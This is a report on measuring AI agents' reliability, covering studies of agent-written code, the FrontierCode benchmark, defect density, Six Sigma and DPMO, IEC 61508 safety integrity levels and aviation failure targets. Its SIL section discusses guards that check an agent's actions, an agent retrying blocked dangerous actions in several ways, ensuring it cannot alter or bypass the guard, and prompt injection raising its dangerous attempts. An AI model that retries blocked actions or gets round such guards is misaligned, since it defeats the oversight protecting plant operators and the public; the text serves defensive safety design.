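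The differences seem smaller in real projects, where programmers decide when to use AI and can edit the result. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub comments crediting an AI tool to find AI-generated code, then compared it with older human code of similar length from the same projects. It found rather small differences on more than 50 measures. Programmers who label AI code may also check it more carefully than others do.

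Later repairs are better evidence of real defects than static-analysis warnings. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, after projects accepted them. Two people labeled a sample of possible follow-up fixes, and a language model judged the rest. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agents did this work in the first half of 2025 or shortly before, so the gap may differ for current agents.

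By contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted fewer of Claude Code's changes (1.1%) than human changes (1.6%) in the same projects. Bug fixes were mentioned in 55% of descriptions of Claude Code's changes, compared with 42% for human changes. This does not show that Claude Code caused more bugs, since developers may have given it more bugs to fix.

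*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes running static analysis immediately before and after each AI change, across more than 6,000 projects, to separate new flaws from old ones. This method also allows each flaw to be tracked over time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which 22.7% of the flaws introduced by agents were still in the latest version of the code.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

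*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. The benchmark tests whether an open-source project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. Maintainers spend over 40 hours on each task and list the criteria for a good change. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would reject a change that fails any of them, and the others cover qualities such as readability. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. Automated tests check most of the behavior, and a language model grades matters such as style.

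One task asked for a new function to handle all of a program's warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the right output, but the change failed a blocker. If someone later altered the function, the lines could end up in different places. A failure rate would not include this defect until that happened.

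Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks, more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The settings were not equal, since Fable ran at a higher effort level than Carbon.

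The 49.1% is an average score. Changes that fail any blocker score zero and no change scores more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of changes pass all the blockers. If the passing changes average 85% of the points, about 58% of changes pass.

Real projects accept agents' changes more often than that. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, projects merged 76% of one group of agent pull requests and 87% of another, compared with 79% of human ones. Within the same projects, though, the agents' rates were 10 and 4 percentage points below the human rate. FrontierCode's tasks are deliberately difficult, and reviews in real projects are often lighter. Research cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests.

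### Defects per thousand actions

An agent that issues refunds may write no code, so the closest equivalent of defect density would be wrong actions per thousand actions, where an action is one step in a run.

The number of wrong actions per thousand is in one respect a better measure than defects per KLOC. It is a failure rate per step, because every action in an agent's log has taken place. The formula for success over many steps can convert it to a rate per task, under the same assumptions as before.

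But people can review and test a line of code before anyone relies on it, while an agent's action usually takes effect at once. If programmers make 20 errors per thousand lines of code, and review and testing remove 95% of them, users receive one defect per thousand lines. If an agent takes 20 wrong actions per thousand and nobody checks them first, all 20 take effect. The owner can allow time for checks by having the agent work on a copy of the data or wait for approval. Coding agents already work this way when they submit pull requests, if someone reviews them.

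Longer output also lowers the density without improving the work. In the study of infrastructure code, the median human pull request had 71 lines, and the medians for the two groups of agents were 247 and 302. If a person leaves one defect in 71 lines, the density is 14 defects per KLOC. If an agent leaves two in 302 lines, the density is only 6.6, even though the change has twice as many defects.

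An agent's error rate per thousand actions can also fall because it takes more actions. An agent that makes one error in 50 actions has a rate of 20 per thousand. If another agent takes 200 actions on the same task and makes two errors, its rate is only 10. The extra actions may be useful checks, or the agent may be rereading the same files. More effort doesn't always improve results. Franzen reports that Fable's average cost per FrontierCode task rose to $44.70 at the highest effort setting, but its score was lower than at the second-highest setting.

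It is also unclear what counts as one action. An agent can delete a hundred files with a hundred commands or with one script, so the same mistaken deletion can count as a hundred wrong actions or one. Lines of code have a similar problem, but a team can set a rule for counting them. With agents, a new model or set of tools can change how much work one action does.

Defect density is useful for comparing versions of the same program, as long as the counting rules and the amount of use stay the same. Teams can apply it to agent-written code under the same conditions, but it doesn't measure how often the program will fail. It is a poor yardstick for an agent's actions, because an agent can lower its errors per step by taking more steps. Counting uncorrected wrong actions per task avoids that problem.

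## Six Sigma and defects per million opportunities

Six Sigma is a quality-control method that the American electronics company Motorola developed in the 1980s. Its best-known target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), where an opportunity is any point at which a product or service could go wrong. Like defect density, DPMO divides defects by the size of the work. But it isn't tied to lines of code, so an agent's owner can apply it to any kind of task after deciding what counts as an opportunity.

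### Motorola's target

In *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma*, Cole interviews Ed Bales, who helped found Motorola's training arm. Bales recalls that in 1974 Motorola sold its television business to the Japanese company Matsushita. Within 18 months, the same workforce had cut defects from about 125 per 100 sets to 25.

In the mid-1980s Bill Smith, a Motorola engineer, noticed that products failed more often than their final tests predicted. According to John Ramberg, an engineering professor writing in Quality Digest in 2000, Smith suggested two main causes. Products had become more complex, which created more opportunities for defects, and manufacturing processes drifted from their targets. Smith persuaded the chief executive to adopt a much stricter standard, and in 1988 Motorola won a national quality award.

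NIST's official profile of the company, *Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award 1988 Winner*, gives the target as 3.4 defects per million products, not per million opportunities. The per-product target is much stricter. If a radio has 1,000 opportunities for a defect, a factory that achieves 3.4 defects per million opportunities will produce about 3,400 defective radios per million.

### What the sigma level means

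Sigma (σ) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around their average. In Ramberg's example, a part may differ from its target size by up to 6 units in either direction. If the standard deviation is 2 units, each limit is three standard deviations from the target, so the process is at three sigma. To reach six sigma, the factory must reduce the standard deviation to 1 unit.

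If the sizes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on the target, a three-sigma process makes 2,700 defective parts per million and a six-sigma process makes two per billion. The advertised figure of 3.4 per million is higher because Six Sigma allows for the average to drift by 1.5 standard deviations toward one of the limits. That limit is then only 4.5 standard deviations away, and 3.4 parts per million fall beyond it.

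For a process at sigma level *s*, the formula is

DPMO = 1,000,000 × [Φ(−(s − 1.5)) + Φ(−(s + 1.5))]

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from the average. The first term covers the nearer limit and the second covers the farther one. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, found that 19 of 26 books with such tables left out the second term. The table below includes it, though it makes little difference above two sigma.

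| Sigma level | Defects per million without drift | DPMO with 1.5σ drift | Opportunities without a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45,500 | 308,770 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 66,811 | 93.3% |
| 4 | 63 | 6,210 | 99.4% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 233 | 99.98% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 3.4 | 99.9997% |

### The 1.5-sigma allowance

Mikel Harry, who developed Six Sigma with Smith, wrote on the website iSixSigma that Smith believed a typical shift was about 1.5 sigma. In another article there, Harry described the allowance as a statistical correction for possible error in a short-term estimate of a process's performance, rather than a literal movement of the average.

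In *The Problem With Sigma Levels*, the statistician Donald Wheeler (2026) calls the 1.5-sigma allowance for drift "completely without foundation in either theory or practice". Some of his clients' processes shifted by 8 or 9 sigma, and one by as much as 30. Ramberg concedes that 1.5 may be a bit large, but he thinks it more ridiculous to assume that a process stays exactly on target, since operators, materials and working conditions change. It makes sense to allow for drift, but a factory has to measure its own process to know how much to allow.

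Wheeler also objects to estimating rare defects from the shape of a curve. He fitted three curves to the same 250 measurements, the largest of which was 27. The curves looked similar over most of the data, but they gave estimates of 39, 257 and 1,870 defects per million beyond a limit of 39.5.

An agent's owner can avoid this problem by counting failed tasks directly. But converting the count into a sigma level brings back the 1.5 allowance, because the usual method is to find how many standard deviations correspond to the observed failure rate and then add 1.5. An agent that fails on 10% of its tasks is at 1.28 + 1.5, or about 2.8 sigma, and even one that fails on half is at 1.5 sigma.

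Adding 1.5 to an agent's sigma rating assumes that its performance drifts. An agent that fails on 10% of its tasks is rated 2.8 sigma, which implies that it would fail on only about 0.27% without drift. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks in a short test, the same allowance implies that it will fail on about 20% in long-term use. An agent may well do worse in use than in a test, but Motorola's experience with electronics gives no reason to expect a drop of that size.

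### Rolled throughput yield

The yield of a step is the share of units that pass through it without a defect. Multiplying the yields of all the steps gives the rolled throughput yield, which is the probability that a unit gets through the whole process without a defect or a repair.

Minitab's *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?* gives the example of a factory that prints, laminates and cuts labels. Of 1,000 labels, 950 come out of printing in good condition, 800 of those survive laminating, and 700 of those survive cutting. The yields are 95%, 84% and 88%, and their product is 70%.

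*Six Sigma Measurements* (2012), lecture slides from Florida International University, describes a ten-step process with step yields from 82% to 95%. Only 27% of units get through all ten steps without a defect.

Suppose an agent processes invoices in four stages, with these first-attempt yields:

- reading the invoice: 99%
- matching it to an order: 97%
- checking the tax: 98%
- recording the payment: 99%

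If mistakes at different stages are independent, the rolled throughput yield is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 93.2%. If the agent notices and corrects its mistakes on three quarters of the remaining invoices, it finishes 98.3% of all invoices correctly. The gap of about five percentage points is the share of invoices it got right only after correcting mistakes, which takes time and money.

FIU's slides call such repairs a "hidden factory" and say they add no value, which is too harsh for some agents. A coding agent that runs its tests and fixes the program when one fails is working as a good programmer would. Its rolled throughput yield may be low even if nearly all its finished work is correct. The owner can use this measure to find which stage causes the most repeated work, but needs the final success rate to judge reliability.

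### Choosing the opportunity

DPMO is calculated from three numbers:

DPMO = defects / (units × opportunities per unit) × 1,000,000

One product in FIU's slides had 74 defects in 80 units, almost one per unit. But each unit had 60 opportunities for a defect, or 4,800 in all, so the rate was 15,417 defects per million opportunities (DPMO), about 3.7 sigma. If the defects were scattered at random, about 60% of the units had at least one.

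An agent's sigma level also depends on what counts as an opportunity. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks and each task takes 50 steps. If each task is an opportunity, the agent has 100,000 DPMO and is at about 2.8 sigma. If each step is an opportunity, the method in FIU's slides takes the 50th root of the overall yield, 0.9, to get a yield per step of 0.9979. The same agent then has about 2,100 DPMO and is at about 4.4 sigma.

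Counting smaller opportunities improves the figures further. If each step produces an average of 620 tokens, a task has 31,000 tokens. With each token counted as an opportunity, an agent that fails on one task in ten meets the six-sigma standard.

| Opportunity | Opportunities per task | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 | 100,000 | 2.8 |
| Stage of five steps | 10 | 10,500 | 3.8 |
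| Step | 50 | 2,100 | 4.4 |
| Token | 31,000 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

These figures assume that failures are independent and that a single failure ruins the task. Without those assumptions the numbers change, but counting opportunities in smaller units still lowers the DPMO.

Including easy opportunities in the count can also hide a higher error rate on difficult ones. Suppose an agent fills in forms with 40 fields. It copies 30 of them from a customer record without error, but averages 0.08 mistakes per form across the other ten, which require some judgment. Its error rate is 2,000 DPMO over all 40 fields and 8,000 over those ten.

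The owner should define what counts as an opportunity before measuring, because a DPMO figure is meaningless without that definition. Two agents' figures are comparable only if both use the same definition and the same number of opportunities per task.

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, report 3.4 DPMO in *The Six Sigma Agent* for a system in which several language models vote on each action. They count as one opportunity each "atomic action", the smallest part of a task that can usefully stand alone, such as extracting or comparing information. They describe 3.4 DPMO as a rate of defects beyond six standard deviations, which leaves out the allowance of 1.5 standard deviations.

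By Patel and colleagues' own formula, a workflow at 3.4 DPMO can have at most 29 actions if it is to succeed 99.99% of the time. The paper gives the limit as about 29,400 actions, which is a thousand times too high. At that length, about one workflow in ten would fail.

### Whether an agent's work fits the method

Six Sigma builds on statistical process control, a set of methods for monitoring repeated work. They work best when the process is stable, the tolerance is measurable, and the units are nearly identical.

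A stable process still varies, but the pattern of variation stays the same. SAS's *Assumptions and Terminology for Capability Indices* warns that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a defect without this stability. Ramberg notes that many industrial processes fail this condition too.

An agent that gives different answers on different runs can still be in statistical control. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 forms a day and fails on 2% of them on average. If only chance is at work, it will have between 7 and 33 failures on nearly every day. These are its control limits, set three standard deviations either side of the average of 20. A day with 50 failures would be a clear sign that something had changed, such as the model, the instructions or the forms. A smaller change is harder to detect. If the failure rate rose to 2.5%, the count would exceed 33 on only about one day in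 20.

The owner can help keep the process stable by using a fixed version of the model and not changing the instructions. If either changes, the old failure rate may no longer apply, and the owner has to collect new data.

Measurable tolerances are rarer in agents' work than in manufacturing. A factory that makes 10-millimeter rods with a tolerance of 0.05 millimeters can see the average rise from 10.00 to 10.03 and adjust the machine before it makes a bad rod. An invoice total is either right or wrong. If an agent reads $1,250 as $12,500, the previous thousand totals may all have been right, with no sign of drift. The sizes of such errors are also unlikely to follow a bell curve. Response time and cost per task do have measurable limits, so an owner can monitor them much as a factory monitors its rods.

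High-volume work, such as extracting data from invoices, filling in standard forms and sorting messages into categories, often consists of nearly identical units. The form or the list of categories determines the number of opportunities, and a reviewer can usually check each answer against a correct one. An agent that fills in 10,000 forms a day with 40 fields each has 400,000 opportunities, so a target of 3.4 DPMO would allow about 1.4 wrong fields a day.

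Some tasks are more uniform than others. In Patel and colleagues' system, the models disagreed enough to need extra votes on 8% of actions in financial documents, 12% in customer support and 14% in contracts. They attribute the disagreement in customer support to subjective decisions about where to send a request. If two experienced employees would send the same message to different departments, it is unclear whether the agent's choice counts as a defect.

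Defects may also cluster. FIU's slides list random distribution of defects among units as an assumption of Six Sigma. Suppose an agent extracts 20 fields from each of 10,000 invoices and gets 2,000 fields wrong, which is 10,000 DPMO. If the errors are scattered at random, about 82% of invoices have no errors. If they all come from one supplier's unusual layout, with ten errors per invoice, 98% of invoices have none. The owner can then remove every error by sending that supplier's invoices to a person.

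The method suits open-ended tasks poorly. Fixing a bug in a large program or researching a market rarely involves the same work twice, and several different results may be acceptable. An agent could also lower its DPMO by taking more steps, as with errors per thousand actions. An average failure rate over many such tasks can be stable if the mix of tasks stays the same, but it is of little use for predicting whether the agent will fail at a particular task.

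DPMO suits agents that do high-volume work with a fixed number of fields or decisions per task, as long as the owner states what counts as an opportunity and also reports failures per task. The sigma level is better left out because it adds only an unsupported allowance for drift. For open-ended work, failures per task is the clearer measure. The target of 3.4 DPMO has no special significance for agents doing either kind of work, because it comes from Motorola's assumption about drift in manufacturing and doesn't account for how much harm an agent's mistake would do.

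## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a failure target that depends on how much risk a safety system has to remove. The standard IEC 61508 defines four levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, which is the strictest.

### How engineers choose a level

IEC 61508 starts with equipment that can do harm, such as a tank that bursts if the pressure rises too high. A control system normally keeps the pressure within limits. If it doesn't, a separate safety function takes over. A sensor measures the pressure, a small computer finds that it is above a limit, and a valve opens to let gas out, which puts the tank in a safe state.

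Suppose the tank would burst once in ten years without the safety function, and its owner can tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The safety function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most one in 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2. The standard doesn't prescribe a level for any particular function, so the level depends on the risk the owner considers tolerable.

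Adding a safety function is the second-best way to reduce risk. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, IEC 61508 puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. A tank strong enough for any pressure its pump can produce needs no relief valve. Similarly, an agent that cannot delete records doesn't have to be guarded against deleting them.

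The standard defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Engineers may also use its methods to protect equipment or products when a failure would be costly. Applying a SIL to an agent that issues refunds goes beyond the method's main purpose, but the arithmetic is the same.

### The two scales

The standard has one scale for safety functions that rarely have to act and another for those that act often. A low-demand function has to act at most once a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. Its target is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). For functions that act more often or operate continuously, the target is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

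| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The risk reduction factors come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), slides by The 61508 Association, an industry group. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces both failure scales from the standard.

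A function qualifies for SIL 4 on this measure if its failure frequency is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The lowest target the standard permits for a single safety system is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the corresponding figure for low demand is 10⁻⁵. According to a note in a draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), these minimums reflect what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, and simpler systems may do better.

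The per-demand and hourly scales match at about one demand a year. A function that fails on one demand in ten and faces one demand a year fails once in ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is close to the upper limit of SIL 1 on the hourly scale. With more frequent demands, the same function can get different levels on the two scales.

### Where the hardware figures come from

The 61508 Association's slides apply the figures to random hardware failures. Suppose the tank's valve sticks at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, and nobody notices until the next test, which takes place every *T* hours. The probability that the valve is already stuck rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one. Its average is therefore

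PFD ≈ λT / 2

If the valve sticks once in a million hours and technicians test it once a year, its PFD is about 0.0044. That is within the SIL 2 band but above the tank's target of one in 500, or 0.002. Testing the valve every three months lowers its PFD to 0.0011, which leaves 0.0009 for the sensor and the computer. A SIL applies to the whole chain, so a plant cannot reach SIL 2 just by buying a better valve.

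More frequent testing lowers the PFD because technicians find and repair a stuck valve sooner. It wouldn't lower the PFD of an agent that overlooks one alarm in 500 because it misreads the message. The agent has no broken part to replace, and after a successful test it is just as likely to misread the next alarm. To lower its PFD, developers would have to change the model, the instructions or the tools.

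### How the standard judges software

A low enough PFD or PFH is only one of three conditions for meeting a SIL. The other two, according to the industrial equipment maker ABB, are architectural constraints and systematic capability. Architectural constraints limit, for example, how far a system can depend on a single part. Systematic capability measures how well the design process guards against mistakes in specification, design and software. It has four grades, SC 1 to SC 4, which correspond to the four SILs.

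The standard uses this second measure because, according to the IEC draft, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". Developers follow prescribed techniques for specifying, writing, testing and changing software, with greater rigor at higher levels. If they meet all the requirements, they may claim that the safety function achieves its target failure rate. The requirements are based on industrial experience and judgment, and nobody has shown by measurement that a program developed to SC 3 fails ten times less often than one developed to SC 2.

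In Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, the chipmaker lists 16 properties that this process should produce in software. More than 200 requirements contribute to them. Several would be difficult to show for an agent:

- **Repeatability:** two runs of the same task can differ, even at temperature 0.
- **Freedom from ambiguity:** an agent's instructions are usually in ordinary language.
- **Simplicity and understandability:** engineers can't trace a language model's decision through its parameters as they can trace a decision through a short program.

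Making the output repeatable would solve only the first problem. TR 5469 notes that the parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complicated for people to understand, analyze and verify.

Suppose testers give an agent 10,000 simulated alarms and it fails to shut down the plant on five of them. Its measured failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, in the middle of the SIL 3 band. But the agent doesn't meet SIL 3, because its developers can't show the required systematic capability. The measured rate also applies only to alarms similar to those in the test.

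IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software, and one of its annexes gives the number of failure-free demands or hours that would support each safety integrity level for existing software. Daniels and Tudor object that such tests assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. In one of their examples, a program with a counter that can go no higher than 65,535 works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run.

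Their opponents, including Ladkin and Littlewood, defend failure rates for software because its inputs arrive unpredictably. This argument is more convincing for an agent that starts each task afresh than for one that keeps notes from earlier tasks. One wrong note could spoil every later task, and a long run of earlier successes would not help predict this.

### An example with 73 dangerous attempts a year

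Suppose an agent adjusts settings in a chemical plant. It does 200 tasks a day, and in one of every 1,000 it tries to set a reactor's temperature dangerously high. That comes to 73 attempts a year. A guard checks every setting before it takes effect. The owner can tolerate one harmful event per century, or 0.01 a year, and assumes that every attempt the guard misses causes harm.

The permitted probability of a miss is

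0.01 / 73 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁴

The guard may miss about 1.4 attempts in 10,000, which is in the SIL 3 band of the low-demand scale. But 73 demands a year is far more than one, so the standard would use the high-demand scale. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the permitted frequency of dangerous failures is

0.01 / 8,760 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

This looks like SIL 1. Both calculations allow one harmful event per century, but they lead to levels two steps apart.

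The hourly scale suits a guard that breaks down. Schneider Electric, another equipment maker, describes PFH as the hourly probability that a safety system fails dangerously and can't carry out its function. Suppose the guard's electronics break down once a century. The agent makes a dangerous attempt about every five days, so one will get through soon after the breakdown. If people then notice and repair the guard, the result is one harmful event per century. More frequent attempts would reveal the breakdown sooner but wouldn't increase the number of harmful events.

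Now suppose the electronics never break down, but the guard randomly misjudges 1.4 in 10,000 attempts. Each attempt is a new chance to miss, so harmful events increase with the number of attempts.

| Dangerous attempts per year | Harmful events per century if the guard breaks down once a century | Harmful events per century if the guard misses 1.4 in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1 | 1 |
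| 730 | 1 | 10 |
| 7,300 | 1 | 100 |

The owner therefore needs a limit for each kind of failure. If the owner splits the tolerable risk equally between them, the electronics may break down at most 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and the guard may misjudge at most 0.7 attempts in 10,000. Calling the guard "SIL 1" would hide the second limit, which is much harder to meet if the guard has to make judgments. If it only compares two numbers, its errors would come from a bad sensor reading, a wrong threshold or a bug, not from random misjudgment.

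The result also depends on how the agent reacts when the guard stops it and on how many tasks it handles. If the agent tries each blocked action in five different ways, there are 365 attempts a year and the guard may miss only 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ of them, which is in the SIL 4 band. If the agent tries each action only once but handles 10,000 tasks a day, there are 3,650 attempts a year. The permitted miss rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, below the minimum of 10⁻⁵ that the standard sets for a single system on the low-demand scale. The owner would have to make the agent attempt fewer dangerous actions or add another independent safeguard.

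A rate of one attempt in 1,000 tasks also holds only if nobody is trying to provoke the agent. An attacker who hides instructions in a document the agent reads could make dangerous attempts far more common. The third-edition draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyze hazards, though it leaves detailed security requirements to other standards.

A good test record doesn't remove the need for a guard. If a control system doesn't itself meet IEC 61508, engineers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Even if an agent made no dangerous attempts in six months of testing, engineers would therefore still have to assume at least one about every 11 years.

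### The agent behind a guard

The guard in the example can be a short program that rejects any temperature above a fixed limit. Engineers can inspect every line and test every branch without knowing why the agent chose a temperature. They also need to make sure the agent can't change the limit or bypass the guard.

If the agent itself has to decide when to shut down the reactor, it becomes the safety function. Its developers would then have to show that it recognizes nearly every emergency, including ones its tests did not cover.

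Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favor trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems over trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, testing and internal guardrails. They think engineers can't currently understand AI well enough to show that it avoids faults, so they would rely mainly on other parts of the system to detect and contain its errors. They apply this approach to language models as well as to vehicles and other machines.

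Some dangers are hard for a simple guard to detect. To predict whether a self-driving car is about to hit something, the guard needs the positions of the other vehicles, and finding them usually takes AI. A guard on a plant agent has the same difficulty if the safety of an action depends on whether a contractor's email means that a pipe is empty. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of protection, in which simpler or different systems guard the ones that use AI, with conventional software as the last layer. A second language model may make the same mistake as the first, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

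The guard may be able to use a simpler check. It doesn't have to interpret the email if a pressure sensor can show whether the pipe is empty. For a refund agent, a program could require that the refund go to the card used for the purchase and not exceed the original price. These checks would still let through a refund that breaks the company's policy, but they would limit the loss.

Blocking an action doesn't always lead to a safe state. Suppose an agent switches a reactor from one cooling pump to another. If it turns off the first pump and the guard then rejects the command to start the second, the reactor has no cooling. The guard has to check both commands together or make the agent start the second pump first. TR 5469 makes the similar point that a monitor for a moving system has to act while the system can still reach a safe state.

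The limits can also be too strict. TR 5469 calls this kind of guard a "safety cage" and warns that tight limits can make an AI system behave just like the limiter, which removes any benefit from using AI. If the guard allows only one reactor temperature, for example, there is no reason to have an agent choose it.

A person can also act as the guard by approving each action, but this may add new errors. In an example from TR 5469, a self-driving car slows down on black ice. The driver can't see the ice, doesn't understand why the car is so cautious, and takes over. IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety system but doesn't cover the human factors of that system's design in detail.

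### AI in the functional-safety standards

TR 5469, published in 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Parts of one system can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

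The report also distinguishes how people use the AI. The examples in the last column show how an agent might fit each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | An agent decides when to shut down a reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | An agent looks for faults in the shutdown system |
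| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A coding agent writes the guard's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | An agent's mistakes change how often the guard has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An agent works in an isolated environment with no connection to the plant |

According to the report, there are no known adequate methods for Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At level D, engineers can apply the existing standards to technology of any class.

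An agent behind a guard doesn't automatically qualify for level D. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, as the plant agent does. To argue for level D, the owner would have to isolate the agent from the guard and control its behavior well enough that it couldn't affect the safety function. One way might be to cap the number of commands the agent can send and design the guard for the worst case under that cap.

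Level C also includes AI that provides extra protection, as long as its failure isn't critical. For example, the plant's owner could add a language model that looks for suspicious commands within the permitted temperature range. If the simple guard reduces the risk enough by itself, the model can only help, apart from any false alarms. The owner shouldn't count the model's estimated detection rate toward the risk reduction.

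TR 5469 also lets engineers treat an AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behavior and use statistical testing to calculate a confidence interval for its maximum error rate. The test data must be similar to the inputs in actual use, but TR 5469 suggests including rare, serious events in proportion to their risk. If one task in 1,000 involves a dangerous attempt, 10,000 ordinary tasks would test the plant's guard only about ten times, so its testers should create many more such cases. The results can help justify Class II or III technology, but they don't give it a SIL.

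TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to supply them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, its first part will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and AI as a development tool. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification is being written by a joint group of experts from the international committees on AI and functional safety. According to ISO/IEC, the third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft in 2026, and its comment period ended on April 11.

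IEC 61508 is also being revised. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition's general requirements closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The 2025 draft of the general requirements covers Class I software, and Class II software if developers also follow TS 22440. It doesn't cover Class III software. According to a note, engineers can apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class. A customer could therefore run a language model on a computer suitable for SIL 3, but the model would not have SIL 3.

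### Safety engineers on language models

Many of the engineers working on these documents doubt that neural networks can meet the software requirements. In July 2025, a member of a system safety mailing list called the replacement of conventional code by language models in safety-critical systems inexorable. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, replied that nobody he knew on the third edition saw any way for a deep neural network to fulfill the standard's software part. Many of them were instead working on TS 22440, which would set out how to use such networks enclosed by other components. This is one engineer's account of his colleagues' views, but it fits the draft's limited coverage of AI.

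Ladkin also considered whether conventional code written by a language model could satisfy the standard, and his quick answer was no. The standard has over 50 documentation requirements for software, and he wrote that nobody would accept a model's claim to have met them.

His objection is weaker if engineers do the checking themselves. Engineers can review, test and document a program that compares a temperature with a limit, whoever wrote it. They would still have to show that the development process met the standard, including its rules for tools. The third edition adds requirements for software development tools, according to IEC (2026). Analog Devices leaves open whether developers can still produce the necessary evidence when AI generates the code.

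A SIL is the wrong yardstick for an agent itself, because no success rate can replace systematic capability, but it works well for a separate guard that engineers can fully verify. The owner of any agent can still use the underlying calculation by estimating how often the agent attempts a harmful action, deciding how much harm is tolerable, and working out what fraction of those attempts the guard may miss. The owner should report the result as misses per attempt and call it a SIL only if the guard meets the rest of the standard.

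## One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Aviation regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition on an airliner to have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A failure condition is a dangerous state caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all pitch control. The limit applies to each condition separately, so it is much stricter than a limit on crashes. As with safety integrity levels, regulators started with the risk they would accept and derived the equipment requirements from it.

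### Where the number came from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the number to Concorde in the 1960s. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for aircraft manufacturers, gives the British regulators' reasoning:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems, so the limit for all systems together should be 10⁻⁷ per hour.
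3. An aircraft would have no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and each could have an equal share.

The calculation is

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred conditions was an assumption. For Concorde, the regulators had limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions, and checking every hazard against one total proved "onerous and somewhat impractical". Giving each condition a fixed share of the total let engineers assess it separately. But if an aircraft had 300 conditions that all just met the limit, their combined probability would be three times what the regulators intended.

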